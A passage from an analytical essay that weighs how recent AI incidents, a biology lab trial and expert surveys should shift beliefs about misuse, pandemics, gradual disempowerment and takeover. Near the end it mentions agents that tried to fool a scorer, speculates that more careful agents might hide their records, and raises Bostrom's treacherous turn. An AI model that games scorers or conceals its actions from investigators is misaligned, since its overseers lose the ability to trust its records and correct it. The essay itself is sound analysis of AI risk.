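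People who worry about misuse can reasonably see the campaign as an early form of the attacks they expect. Sceptics can answer that states spied on one another's computers long before Claude existed, and that outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% estimate because Anthropic holds the records. Both sides probably expected some state to try this by 2025. If one side had given it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8, someone who thought the two views equally likely should move only to about 53:47 in favour of the first.

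Someone who fears AI takeover might be alarmed too, because a hostile AI would need the same ability to run an attack with little human help. But Claude was working for the hackers, so the campaign is not evidence of hostile goals. Evidence about ability can raise concern about both threats without changing how they rank. If a discovery raised a researcher's estimated probability of catastrophic cyber misuse from 2% to 3%, and of AI takeover from 4% to 6%, she would still think takeover twice as likely.

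### The laboratory trial

Of these cases, only the trial of AI help for laboratory novices had a randomly assigned comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together stood in for work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

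These percentages represent only four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could rule out a very large effect much better than a modest one. When each possible effect is paired with the baseline success rate that best fits the data, the result is about seven times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it triples the success rate. It is only about 1.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it raises the rate by 40%. A reader who began with even odds between no effect and each alternative would end at 88:12 against the tripling and 58:42 against the 40% increase.

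Researchers could also disagree about the results on the separate tasks. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five, and a combined analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range includes both no benefit and a doubling, sceptics and people who worry about pandemics can each cite it.

The trial tested only one step, whether AI gives a novice practical laboratory skill. It did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, which OpenAI and Anthropic both treat as a separate, higher threshold, or whether anyone with the skill would want to start a pandemic. The models tested are more than a year old, so the trial is poor evidence about what today's models can do.

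Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. A model can do well on such a written test without making a novice much better at lab work, which is a reason for caution about these tests. The specialists also forecast the risk if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and laboratory trials bear much more directly on that condition.

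### Evidence of a slow loss of influence

Gradual disempowerment begins when AI replaces people's work, and researchers can already measure some of that. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

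This is evidence for the first step, but it barely helps distinguish gradual disempowerment from the more ordinary story that a new technology displaces some workers and creates other jobs, because both predict fewer openings for young programmers. They differ on what follows. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments and firms to respond less to people whose work they no longer need, and the payroll records can't show whether that is happening. Economists can also dispute how much of the fall AI caused, since technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates later rose.

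The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of growing reliance on AI. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 of computing credit on AI agents to read them. They said the work would otherwise have been infeasible and that they had to defer substantially to the agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment can see people starting to lose the ability to supervise AI without AI. A sceptic can reply that three people chose the questions, caught some of the errors and published their doubts, much as scientists do with any unreliable instrument.

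For concentration of power, forecasts are easier to find than events. In a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two already are, according to the index it used. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. Some experts argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast shows that the experts take the threat seriously, but it can't change the odds other researchers assign in the way an event would, because it comes from the same beliefs that are in dispute.

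### Whether experts changed their priorities

No published survey appears to compare the same people's rankings of threats before and after the 2026 incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey would make a good baseline because it closed on 10 June, a month before the attack. Its median expert gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid.

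Analysts could not attribute a later increase to the attack without accounting for an earlier trend. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute had repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society, and experts already expected a larger effect than they had the year before.

The figures that have circulated since July can't fill the gap:

- Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but most saw the main risks in how people use AI and in its social effects. The survey has no earlier round for comparison.
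- Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, discusses a survey whose median respondent put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. Its data come from December 2024.
- Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a regularly updated set of forecasts in September. AI models produce them, so they don't record experts' opinions.

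The October survey is still useful evidence against the impression that everyone now worries mainly about rogue AI. But it was small, and a researcher who named misuse in October might have named it even more firmly in June.

Public statements have been more dramatic. Transformer reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". These statements had political weight, but nobody had to rank threats to make or sign them. Many signatories may have held the same view for years and only now found it safe or useful to say so, and employees who were unmoved had no statement to sign.

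An incident can also raise concern about a threat while the response to the incident lowers the estimated risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful about an international agreement after the employees' statement, which raised his implied estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. A survey that measured only the probability of doom could miss both changes if they cancelled out.

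### The bias towards visible threats

The attack on Hugging Face took days, and investigators published their findings within seven weeks. Social scientists might need decades to establish that voters had lost influence because of AI. A funder who waits for incidents will therefore learn about sudden threats first, even if slow ones are just as serious.

Suppose two threats are equally likely and equally bad, but the first produces a visible warning incident in 40% of years and the second in only 4%. Over five years, the first has a 92% chance of producing at least one incident (1 − 0.6⁵), and the second has an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵). A funder who supports work only on threats that have already produced an incident will probably fund work on the first and neglect the second.

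The rule that makes incidents informative can also correct for this. Five years without a warning should reduce belief in the first threat from 50% to about 7%, because a warning was very likely if the threat was real, but should reduce belief in the second only from 50% to about 45%. The lack of a scandal about gradual disempowerment is weak evidence against it, since few people who believe in it expected a scandal by now.

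Surveys can have the same bias, because a question about an event favours threats that arrive as events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that researchers might learn something about larger risks from smaller, observable losses. This is sensible for cyberattacks, but a steady loss of political influence may never cause smaller disasters that researchers could count.

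Harford also thinks alarm about AI distracts people from dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the focus on existential risk and superintelligence works against a broader idea of safety. Neither source measures how much attention has shifted. Repeating the February 2026 survey of safety leaders would show whether they still prefer extra work on takeovers by people to extra work on misaligned AI.

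Some sudden threats are nearly invisible too. An AI waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn would give no warning, and people planning a coup would hide any secret loyalties they had built into an AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a long trail because they were trying to fool a scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent altering its records to deceive people. More careful agents might leave researchers fewer incidents to study and a falsely reassuring record.

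The record also depends on what companies notice and disclose. NPR reports that independent researchers found further incidents and say OpenAI knew about them but kept quiet. Better monitoring could raise the number of known incidents even while the danger falls. Anyone who uses incident counts to set priorities therefore also needs to know how hard people were looking.
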